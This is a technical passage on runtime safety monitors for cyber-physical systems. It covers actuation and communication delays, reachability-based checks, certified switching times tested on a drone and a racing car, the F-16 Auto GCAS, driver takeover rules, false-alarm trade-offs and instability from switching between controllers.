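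| Communication | The new command travels to the brakes | 50 ms |
| Actuation | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 250 ms |
| Total | | 500 ms |

Each stage waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. A shorter control cycle reduces only the first of them directly.

Communication takes longer when several machines have to coordinate. In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), each agent calculates all the states it could reach over the next period and sends this forecast to the others. The agents need time to calculate, encode, transfer and decode it before they can check it for collisions. If a forecast covers two seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, only 1.7 seconds of it are still useful.

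### What half a second costs

In the basic braking case, a car at v = 20 m/s with brakes of b = 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the total delay is T = 0.5 seconds, and the advanced controller may accelerate at a = 3 m/s² until the brakes respond. The car then needs 56.6 metres:

| Part of the distance | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from the original speed | v²/(2b) | 40 m |
| Travel during the delay at the original speed | vT | 10 m |
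| Extra travel because the car speeds up | ½aT² | 0.375 m |
| Extra braking because the car is now faster | [(v + aT)² − v²]/(2b) | 6.225 m |
| Total | | 56.6 m |

A monitor that didn't account for the delay would send the braking command when the car was 40 metres from the wall. By the time the brakes responded, the car would be 29.6 metres away and moving at 21.5 m/s, and it would hit the wall at almost 13 m/s.

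The last three parts combine into one formula for the margin:

(1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²) = 1.6 × 10.375 = 16.6 metres.

The second bracket is the distance the car covers during the delay. Each metre reduces the margin by 1.6 metres, because the car travels that metre and also gains speed, which lengthens its braking distance.

Relative to braking distance, delay matters most at low speed. At 5 m/s the car needs only 2.5 metres to brake, but the half-second delay adds 4.6 metres. Better brakes would do little to shorten the stopping distance of a slow delivery robot with a slow computer.

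### Shrinking the recoverable set

Designers usually allow for delay by shrinking the monitor's safe region by a margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step, as in the earlier one-cycle example. In the multi-agent design of Mehmood and colleagues, the monitor returns control to the advanced controller only when the machine is several margins inside the recoverable set, so that it doesn't have to switch back to the backup immediately.

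At 20 m/s and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car's spare distance shrinks at 32 metres per second. Multiplying that rate by the half-second delay gives a margin of 16 metres, which is 60 centimetres too small because the spare distance shrinks faster as the car speeds up. The same shortcut was only 3.5 millimetres short in the earlier example, which had a 50-millisecond cycle and gentler acceleration. The error grows with the square of the delay, so a shortcut that is harmless for one control cycle can cause a crash if the designer applies it to the whole chain of delays.

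Calculating the margin from the fastest rate possible during the delay fixes this. The car can reach 21.5 m/s, and at that speed the spare distance shrinks by 34.4 metres per second, so the margin becomes 17.2 metres. That is slightly more than necessary, but safe.

The monitor can sometimes use a smaller margin because the commands it has already approved are known. If the car is certain to hold its speed until the brakes respond, it needs only 50 metres in total. It needs the full 56.6 metres only when the monitor must allow for the worst command the advanced controller could send. A larger margin also causes more interventions when nothing is wrong.

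### Errors in the state estimate

Like a delay, an estimation error means that the monitor must trigger braking farther from the wall. Suppose the car's measured position could be wrong by one metre and its measured speed by 0.5 m/s. The monitor must allow for the car being a metre closer to the wall than measured and moving at 20.5 m/s. With the same half-second delay, it must trigger braking when the measured distance falls to 60 metres instead of 56.6.

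Reducing the error often makes the estimate slower to respond to change. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot must estimate how sharply its path bends, because this affects which states its backup controller can recover from. Its software fits a circle to the waypoints around the robot. With 30 waypoints on each side, the fit smooths out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the monitor may fail to intervene. With five on each side, the estimate follows bends accurately, but noise can trigger unnecessary interventions.

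Jäger and colleagues used the narrow window in their idealised simulation and the wide one on the real robot, where noise was a problem. They accepted some risk of missing a bend in return for fewer false alarms. This risk didn't affect their tests on circular tracks, because a circle bends equally everywhere. Those tests are therefore good evidence about delays and imperfect dynamics, but little evidence of how well the monitor handles a sudden bend.

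### Getting an answer before the deadline

Monitors that check safety while the machine runs have to trade accuracy against speed. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with an algorithm that produces a rough answer quickly and improves it for as long as time allows.

The algorithm encloses the machine's possible states in a box. It calculates how fast each face of the box could move outwards during a short time step, and enlarges the box accordingly. Repeating this produces a chain of boxes. Long steps make the boxes larger than necessary, but they never leave out a reachable state, as in the reachability analysis described earlier. Starting from a box also accounts for estimation error, because the first box can contain every state consistent with the measurements.

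*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) used this algorithm on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The first pass divides the look-ahead period into ten steps. If time remains, the software halves the step length and starts again, which roughly doubles the work. Suppose it has 20 milliseconds and the first pass takes 2. The second and third take 4 and 8, which leaves 6. A fourth would take 16, so the software stops and uses the result of the third.

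If time runs out early, the boxes are larger than necessary and the monitor may reject a safe command, but it won't approve a dangerous one if the model is right. The algorithm still has to finish its first pass, which an ordinary operating system can't guarantee. Musau and colleagues ran their software on standard Linux. They estimated how long each further pass would take, but chose to fit in as many passes as possible and risk occasionally missing a deadline.

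Their monitor also has a limitation that faster computing wouldn't remove. It checks whether the car would hit anything within the look-ahead period if the present command continued, but not whether the backup controller could still save the car at the end of that period. With a two-second look-ahead at 30 m/s, the monitor would first detect a wall 60 metres away, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. For a car holding its speed, the look-ahead period must be at least v/(2b) plus the total delay. Bak and colleagues avoid this problem by using Lyapunov theory to establish the states from which the backup controller can recover.

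*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), a longer version of the original work, combines calculations made in advance with calculations at runtime. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, the verified region was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The calculation also ran on ARM processors and on small, cheap Atmel AVR microcontrollers.

For strict deadlines, engineers need an upper limit on how long the calculation can take. A known limit is more useful to a safety argument than a much smaller average. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* adapts the algorithm to provide a limit on this worst-case execution time (WCET). A single setting determines the precision, so the software can choose the most precise version that is certain to finish in the time left. On an Infineon microcontroller, the smallest limit was 32.861 milliseconds,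 which leaves only about 17 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle for everything else.

If a check overruns its time limit, Black-Box Simplex treats this as a refusal and follows the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues suggest similar limits for the two controllers, since a faulty program may get stuck in an infinite loop and never produce a command.

This turns slow computing into a performance problem. A car whose checks always overran would follow its stored plan to the end and stop, which is inconvenient but safe if stopping is safe. A classical Simplex monitor can use the same rule, because its last successful check showed that the backup controller could take over from the next state. But a time limit on the check doesn't compensate for slow brakes or old measurements, so the stored plan or the recoverable set must already allow for them.

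### Average and worst-case latency

Jäger and colleagues measured how long their monitor took in each of 81,749 control cycles on the real robot. The average was 0.0281 milliseconds and the longest was 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times as long. Even the longest used less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period.

The safety proof requires the monitor to switch in time in every cycle, so the worst case matters most. A monitor that is on time in 99.99% of cycles could still be late in the one when the robot is about to leave its recoverable set. Lateness may even be more likely then, because this monitor compares the proposed command with its backup options one at a time and stops at the first that could still recover the robot. It therefore does the most comparisons when none of them can.

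The average is almost useless for predicting the worst case. The standard deviation was 0.0396 milliseconds, so the longest check was more than 100 standard deviations above the average. If the times followed a bell curve, a delay that long would practically never occur, but one did within about 68 minutes of operation. Jäger and colleagues say the gap needs a formal timing analysis.

The longest measured time also doesn't set a limit on future ones. If the cycles were independent, 81,749 of them without an overrun would rule out only overrun rates above about 2.6 per hour, with 95% confidence. The true rate is probably far lower, since no check came close to 50 milliseconds, but the measurements alone can't establish that it is as low as aviation requires.

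Computation also accounted for very little of the look-ahead this robot needed. In a realistic simulator, looking ten cycles ahead kept the robot within one metre of its path. With the same look-ahead on the real robot, the backup with two settings still exceeded that limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. Looking 15 cycles ahead, or 0.75 seconds, was enough, and the largest deviation was then 0.68 metres. The longest check took less than 1% of that time. Most of the extra time had to cover effects missing from the model. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model, so they can calculate the look-ahead instead of finding it by trial and error.

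### The last certified moment to switch

A monitor can prepare a handover in advance if it can calculate how much time is left to switch. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this calculation. The advanced controller can be aggressive or experimental, and the proof of recovery covers only the backup controller.

The method starts from a *recovery path* that the backup controller would follow by itself. This path can end in a stop or keep going, like a cautious line around the track for a racing car. Let L be the distance between the machine's state and the state it should have at that moment on the recovery path. Engineers choose the measure of distance so that the backup controller makes L shrink at a rate of at least γ. The *certified tube* is the set of all states with L ≤ r, where r is small enough that the whole tube is safe and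 the backup controller's commands stay within the machine's limits.

If the backup controller takes over at time τ anywhere inside the tube, then at every later time t

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) L(τ).

The machine therefore stays in the tube after the switch and approaches the recovery path exponentially. Every state in the tube is recoverable, and the result also gives the speed of recovery, which a yes-or-no check doesn't.

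Wind and model errors can push the machine away from the path. Suppose they can increase L at a rate of at most D. At the edge of the tube, the backup controller reduces L at a rate of at least γr, so the machine stays inside if

D ≤ γr.

L then settles to at most D/γ. For example, if r is 1 metre and γ is 0.5 per second, the machine stays inside the tube under any disturbance up to 0.5 metres per second. A steady disturbance of 0.2 metres per second would leave it within 0.4 metres of its path. A backup controller with a larger γ corrects errors faster, so it can handle the same disturbance in a narrower tube.

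To decide when to switch, the monitor predicts how the machine will move under the advanced controller and finds when it would first leave the tube. This is the last certified switching time. If the prediction is right, the backup controller can take over safely at any moment up to then. The prediction may show the machine returning to the tube later, but the monitor ignores this because recovery isn't guaranteed while the machine is outside the tube.

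An optimiser chooses a good moment to switch within the permitted period, based on how far the machine is from the recovery path, how much switching to the backup controller would improve on carrying on, and how abruptly the commands would change. A poor choice makes the handover less smooth, but every permitted choice is safe. In a two-dimensional example, the best time to switch was 0.70 seconds ahead and the last certified time was 1.71 seconds ahead.

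Because predictions can be wrong, the monitor also rechecks the measured state. Let V = L²/2, let V̇ be its present rate of change, and let C be a limit on how fast that rate can itself change. The machine is certain to remain in the tube for the next s seconds if

V + V̇s + ½Cs² ≤ r²/2.

The last term on the left allows for the danger growing faster as time passes. The simple margin for the car left this out, which made it 60 centimetres too short.

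This recheck needs more information than the main result. Berrueta and colleagues say that their framework requires no model of the advanced controller, but someone has to establish C for the machine while that controller is running. A neural network that jumps from full braking to full acceleration can change V̇ almost instantly, and then no useful C exists. The monitor could instead assume the worst possible V̇ for any command, as in the braking example, but it would then switch sooner.

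The size of the tube also determines how long the advanced controller can stay in control. Berrueta and colleagues enlarge the tube step by step and accept each new shape only after checking that the whole tube is still safe. In the two-dimensional example, the final tube covered 82.9% of the viability kernel.

#### The quadrotor

Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly 12 metres past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The fast plan assumed a radius of only 0.30 metres and would have hit the obstacle. The recovery path allowed for the full 0.80 metres. They ran each method on the same 20 trials, with varying obstacles, starting states and gusts of wind.

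| Method | Safe arrivals | Average time | Average path | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier-function filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Backup control barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.40 m | 0.227 m |
| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.34 m | 0.146 m |

The new method was 22.5% faster than the backup control barrier function, which blended the commands of the two controllers. In seven trials the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switching time. The monitor switched there and the drone recovered every time.

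The standard filter's failures are weak evidence about the method, because its safety rule used the wrong radius, 0.30 metres. The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, since both methods used the same two controllers and were given the obstacle's largest possible size. But the tube allowed the drone to stray at most 8 centimetres from the recovery path, so the drone could follow the fast plan only while that plan stayed very close to the cautious one. Much of the time saved probably came from flying a good recovery path without a filter interfering.

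Before the flights, a computer checked that all 20 tubes met the conditions for recovery without disturbances. Some gusts were stronger than the condition D ≤ γr allows. The drone stayed inside its tube anyway, which suggests the condition is stricter than necessary, but the theorem doesn't cover those flights, so the evidence for them comes from the simulation.

#### The racing car

The second test used a full-size IndyNXT racing car on a wet track at up to 20 m/s. The advanced controller followed an aggressive racing line, and the backup controller followed a conservative one. The monitor tracked the car's sideways distance from the conservative line and its rate of change. The tube allowed a distance of up to 1.41 metres when the rate was zero, and a rate of up to 0.82 m/s when the distance was zero.

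A handover on this car takes time because it switches to a different planner and tracking controller. Berrueta and colleagues modelled it as lasting 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres. The monitor therefore checked whether the car would still be inside the tube when a handover finished. Both planners predicted five seconds ahead and updated their predictions about ten times a second.

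In one corner, the monitor predicted that in 1.68 seconds a handover would no longer end inside the tube. It scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds ahead, 0.93 seconds before the predicted problem. The car's sideways distance stayed below 0.5 metres and its rate of change below 0.5 metres per second, and both then fell.

The 30-minute run included eight recoveries. The sum of the two numbers is a rough measure of error. It was between 0.25 and 0.80 just before the switches and below 0.09 after every recovery, and its median fell from 0.38 to 0.04.

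These are strong results for a real car in the rain, but they don't test a switch at the last certified moment. Most of the switches happened well before the limit, and a total error of 0.80 is inside the tube however it divides between distance and rate. Eight successes out of eight also rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. The onboard calculation also simplified the theory. It treated the effect of the half-second handover as proportional to the handover's length, and it acted on a predicted problem only if the problem appeared in several successive predictions, which takes up some of the warning time. The theory covers only a single switch to the backup controller. Going back to the aggressive line requires a separate condition, which Berrueta and colleagues leave for future work.

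### A human as the backup

Some automated cars rely on a human driver as one of their backups. A driver can handle many situations that a simple braking program can't, but is much slower to take over. A car that stayed at 20 m/s while waiting ten seconds for the driver would travel 200 metres before it began its 40 metres of braking.

UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. The manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.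 If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or steer by itself.

For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never responds. An amendment raised the maximum speed allowed by the regulation from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s², the usual limit on braking during the manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The system must therefore issue its request at least 524 metres before the event, compared with about 201 metres at 60 km/h.

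That distance doesn't depend on how fast the driver reacts. The backup controller in the safety proof is the automated stop, and handing control to the driver is a preferred way to continue the journey. This division is sensible because drivers' reaction times vary too much to give a reliable upper limit.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated 70 miles per hour, the slowest driver's car would have covered about 800 metres in that time. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers, but some need longer.

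*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device such as a phone, and when they had already experienced a takeover. Many experiments test drivers who know that a takeover request is coming and have practised responding to one, so the results may be too optimistic for a driver who hasn't had a request in months. A remote operator who supervises several vehicles may take longer still.

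The time until the driver touches the controls understates how long the car is without a competent backup, because a driver can grip the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse after taking over.

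## Switching too early, and the F-16 system that waits until the last moment

Every allowance for delay and error makes the monitor switch sooner, and usually the danger it allows for isn't there. Suppose a car's sensors can see 40 metres ahead. If its brakes respond instantly and slow it at 5 m/s², it can safely travel at up to 20 m/s. If its monitor allows for the half-second delay from the previous section, the limit drops to about 16.2 m/s. The car is then nearly a fifth slower on every trip, even when nothing goes wrong.

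A *false alarm* is a switch that safety didn't require. A *missed alarm* is a failure to switch when the machine is about to leave its recoverable states. A monitor that never raises a false alarm is *transparent*, the property that the second theorem for Black-Box Simplex guarantees under strict conditions. (In Hobbs and colleagues, transparency means something else: how well the operator understands what the system is doing.)

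### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitor brakes when the measured spare distance falls below a threshold. The measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre. On an ordinary approach to a wall, the driver brakes with 3 metres to spare. On a dangerous approach, the spare distance falls to zero and the monitor has to act at once. For a single measurement at the closest point, the chances of error are:

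| Threshold | Missed alarm on a dangerous approach | False alarm on an ordinary approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 0.13% |
| 1 m | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 m | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 m | 0.13% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A better sensor can reduce both. With half the measurement error, a threshold of 1.5 metres lowers both rates to 0.13%. Dangerous approaches are rare. If there are 10,000 ordinary approaches for each dangerous one, the 3-metre threshold causes about 5,000 false alarms per emergency.

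The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts. Lift doors must never miss a person standing between them, and a false alarm matters little because people can take the stairs. In an aircraft, a false alarm interrupts the mission, and the pilot may respond by turning the system off. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) say that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable safety systems that raise too many false alarms. A system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only about 78% if a fifth of pilots switched it off, fewer than a system that prevented 90% and stayed on.

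### How Auto GCAS works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The pilot fills the advanced controller's role. The system is designed to prevent crashes in which pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

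In each cycle, the system estimates the aircraft's position and motion and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. It compares this path with a digital terrain map that has a safety buffer added. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path touches the buffered terrain. The autopilot then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It releases control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

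The F-16 system is a Simplex monitor that checks a backup plan during flight, and the plan is always the same manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, that it needs little computing, and that pilots trust it because they learned it in training.

A strong recovery also lets the system wait longer. Suppose an aircraft with its wings level is diving at speed v and angle γ, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is

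(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends at 100 metres per second, which gives these limits:

| Strength of the pull | Height lost | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 134 m | 1.3 s |
| 3 g | 264 m | 2.6 s |
| 2 g | 513 m | 5.1 s |

A 2 g recovery would have to interrupt the pilot almost four seconds earlier than a 5 g one. If the wings aren't level, the aircraft loses roughly another 100 metres of altitude for each second it spends rolling.

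In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

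The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks below doing no harm because an automatic pull-up can itself cause an accident, for example while the aircraft is connected to a tanker. NASA explained in slides from 2009 that the first requirement means the system should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

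Auto GCAS therefore doesn't activate during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. It also stays inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make the autopilot roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off.

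The second requirement reflects how pilots might react to false alarms. SpaceDaily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot In Fourth* reports that the fighter community at first opposed the system, which had begun as a safety device for other flight tests. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up. If so, preventing false alarms is part of preventing collisions, which helps explain the order of the requirements.

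### Setting the moment

The developers relied on pilots' judgement to decide what counts as too early. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the recovery's timing and their own anxiety. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also describes using a pilot-activated recovery to set the criteria for false alarms.

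The study measured *time available*, which is how long a recovery can be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. A recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds available did not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

This criterion leaves a window of only 1.5 seconds. In the 30-degree dive above, a 5 g recovery has to start between 284 and 134 metres above the ground. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, it has to start between about 30 and 4 metres, so a 20-metre error in the terrain map would use up more than a second of the window. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, call this window the "nuisance budget", and every buffer for bad maps, imprecise navigation or slow controls has to fit into it.

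Very low flight can leave too little room even for the system's normal buffers, so the pilot can switch from the normal setting to a minimum one, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The last test flight went through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check that low flying didn't trigger needless pull-ups, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

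### The service record

The system had a long test history before it entered service. According to NASA's slides, an experimental F-16 made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. Air Combat Command reports that a later test programme, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would rule out failure rates above about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. That figure must measure something else, because a 2% failure rate would have produced about 33 failures in the 1,670 pull-ups.

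The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That November, the system made its first save by pulling an aircraft out of a steep strafing dive. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures, as a minimum, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The count includes no F-35s, although the F-35 has had the system since 2019.

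These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. We can't tell from them what share of crashes the system prevents, because Lockheed Martin publishes no matching count of false activations or of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year. The system has made about one save a year, but the two rates are only roughly comparable because the size of the fleet and the amount of flying changed, and many aircraft didn't have the system at first.

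The simplest reason for losses was that installing the system across the fleet took time. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun fitting it. Older F-16s without compatible digital computers had to wait for a different version. The system is also not designed to prevent every crash, such as those during landing, at very low speed, or after the pilot has switched it off.

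### The trade-off in light aircraft

There are better numbers on false alarms for a related system that NASA designed for light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, the system prevented a collision 98.45% of the time. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains.

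To measure false alarms, the researchers replayed more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California. On 34.05% of them, the system would have activated unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports. Practice landings were a common trigger, because the descent towards the runway looks like the start of a crash until the pilot climbs away again. In the simulations, most recoveries left a comfortable gap above the ground, which also suggests that the system activates earlier than it needs to.

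Those flights lasted a little over 3,000 hours, so the system would have activated needlessly at least about 0.9 times an hour. LeClair and colleagues report 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of US general aviation. Hook and colleagues estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to a quarter of these accidents, or about one per 400,000 hours. That would mean more than 350,000 needless activations for every fatal accident prevented. Even if better tuning reduced needless activations to one flight in a thousand, there would still be about a thousand for every fatal accident prevented.

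The 34% figure is probably too high for a system on a real aircraft. The flight recordings included position, altitude and speed but not quantities such as bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate. An error in the recorded altitude also caused at least one of the false activations. LeClair and colleagues tested a version of the same NASA software in the air for 61.3 hours and describe its nuisance rate as low, including near airports. They would have had more than 50 needless activations at the replay's rate. But a 61-hour test is too short to show that pilots would leave the system on for years.

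### What the F-16 shows about learned controllers

Auto GCAS shows that a last-moment switch to a simple backup can work on a fast, complicated machine, and that the machine's operators can learn to accept it. It is much weaker evidence that such a backup would work for a neural network, because the advanced controller in this case is the pilot, who is very good and rarely needs rescuing.

A learned controller might need rescuing far more often. If it needed rescuing once an hour and the backup failed 1.55% of the time, as the light-aircraft system did in simulation, the aircraft would crash about every 65 hours. With one rescue per 400,000 hours, it would crash about once in 26 million hours. So a backup that is excellent for a competent pilot can be useless for a bad network. The advanced controller's quality makes no difference in the safety proof only because the proof assumes that the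 backup never fails.

The priorities would also have to change for an unverified network. Putting "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" makes sense when the system would be interrupting a trained pilot with authority over the aircraft, but there is no such reason to defer to an unverified network. The network must not be able to turn the system off, and the conditions that block a recovery become loopholes. For example, a network that let the aircraft get too slow near the ground would disable its own protection, whether or not its training had rewarded that.

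### Several backup controllers

Enlarging the recoverable set can reduce false alarms without increasing missed ones. One way to enlarge it is to supply several backup controllers, so that the monitor has to act only when the last of them is about to become unusable.

For example, a car approaching a wall might be able to brake at 5 m/s² or move 3.5 metres sideways into a free lane, accelerating sideways at up to 5 m/s². The lane change takes about 1.67 seconds.

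| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to change lanes | Latest switch with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 17 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 33 m | 33 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 50 m | 50 m |

At 30 m/s, the second option lets the monitor wait another 40 metres, provided that it can tell whether the lane is free.

Aircraft designers already use this idea. Hobbs and colleagues mention a mid-air collision avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres, and ground-avoidance designs for less agile aircraft that use three or more. In early flight tests, LeClair and colleagues found that a light aircraft with several escape routes might need a much gentler pull than engineers had expected. This matters because certified autopilots on such aircraft generally command less than 2 g. But each manoeuvre needs its own verification. In Hook and colleagues' simulations, climbing right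 turns succeeded 98.78% of the time and climbing left turns 96.61%, and the software predicted left turns less accurately.

Jäger and colleagues apply the idea to the Simplex design for their delivery robot. Before the robot runs, they calculate a separate recoverable region for each backup controller under each range of conditions, such as how sharply the path bends. The monitor uses the region that fits the current bend. A single region for all conditions would have to be small enough for the sharpest bend, so it would cause needless switches on straight paths.

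The monitor can also switch between backups during a recovery, for example to return the machine to its path sooner. However, alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues point to two remedies from switched systems theory: proving that an energy-like function falls at every switch, or keeping each controller active for a minimum time.

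### A monitor that learns when to switch

The monitor could also learn when to switch. Recovery controllers are safe but tend to disrupt whatever the machine is doing, so Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trains the monitor to balance safety against efficiency. The monitor is a reinforcement-learning agent that decides when to deploy a verified recovery controller. In the experiments, it consistently did better than a hand-written rule.

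Such a monitor balances the two kinds of error according to the penalties the designer sets. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a crash and 1 point for an interruption, the monitor should interrupt when waiting would raise the chance of a crash by more than about one in a thousand. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it also allows some risk of a crash in exchange for fewer interruptions.

The obvious objection to a learned monitor is that it brings back the problem Simplex was meant to solve, because the monitor is part of the trusted base. If it is a neural network too, someone has to verify it. Its worst mistakes may come in rare situations that its training data hardly covered, and a better average score in experiments doesn't rule them out.

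A learned switching rule can keep the safety guarantee if a verified check always forces a switch at the edge of the recoverable set. Inside that set, the learned rule may switch earlier, decide when to return control, or choose among backup controllers that have each passed the check. The safety proof still holds because every option open to the learned rule is safe. Without the check, there is no such guarantee, though it is still reasonable to test learned monitors. Hand-written rules for complicated machines often have no proof either, so the choice may be between two unverified rules.

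With this arrangement, the learned rule can't remove a false alarm that the verified check causes. It might make such alarms rarer by intervening gently a few seconds earlier, or by waiting to return control until the advanced controller is unlikely to head straight back to the edge. To let the machine go closer to the edge, engineers still have to prove that a larger set of states is recoverable.

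## When the switch itself causes harm

A switch at exactly the right moment can still do damage. Premise 5 of the safety argument, that the handover itself does no harm, holds automatically in the equations but not on a real machine. Control can bounce between two controllers that each work well alone, the command can jump, and the backup controller can start with out-of-date values in its memory. When several machines share a space, one machine's handover can also endanger another. (Harm that arises after the backup has settled belongs to premise 7.)

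### Two stable controllers that fail in alternation

A controller is *stable* if a machine left under its control returns to its resting point. It is tempting to conclude that a machine with two stable controllers is fine whichever one is in charge. The standard counterexample goes back to Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. The machine has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and its resting point is (0, 0). Under controller 1 it follows ẋ = A₁x, and under controller 2 it follows ẋ = A₂x, where

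A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1].

Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part, −1, makes the motion die away as e^(−t), so both controllers are stable. The imaginary part, 31.6, makes the state circle the resting point about five times a second. Each path is a spiral stretched by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, vertically under controller 1 and horizontally under controller 2.

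Now use controller 1 whenever the state is travelling from the x₁-axis to the x₂-axis, and controller 2 on the way back to the x₁-axis:

1. Start at (1, 0) under controller 1. The solution is x₁ = e^(−t) cos(31.6t) and x₂ = −√10 e^(−t) sin(31.6t).
2. After a quarter turn, which takes 0.0497 seconds, x₁ is zero and x₂ is −√10 × 0.9515 = −3.01. The distance from the resting point has tripled.
3. Switch to controller 2. Its spiral is wide where the first was tall, so the next quarter turn multiplies the distance by 3.01 again. The state arrives at (−9.05, 0).
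4. Switch back to controller 1 and repeat.

Each half turn takes a tenth of a second and multiplies the distance by about 9. Ten half turns take just under a second and multiply it by 3.7 billion. If controller 1 had stayed in charge, the second quarter turn would have undone the growth of the first, and the half turn would have shrunk the distance by about 9%. If the switching rule had used the same two controllers in the opposite order, each half turn would have divided the distance by 11.

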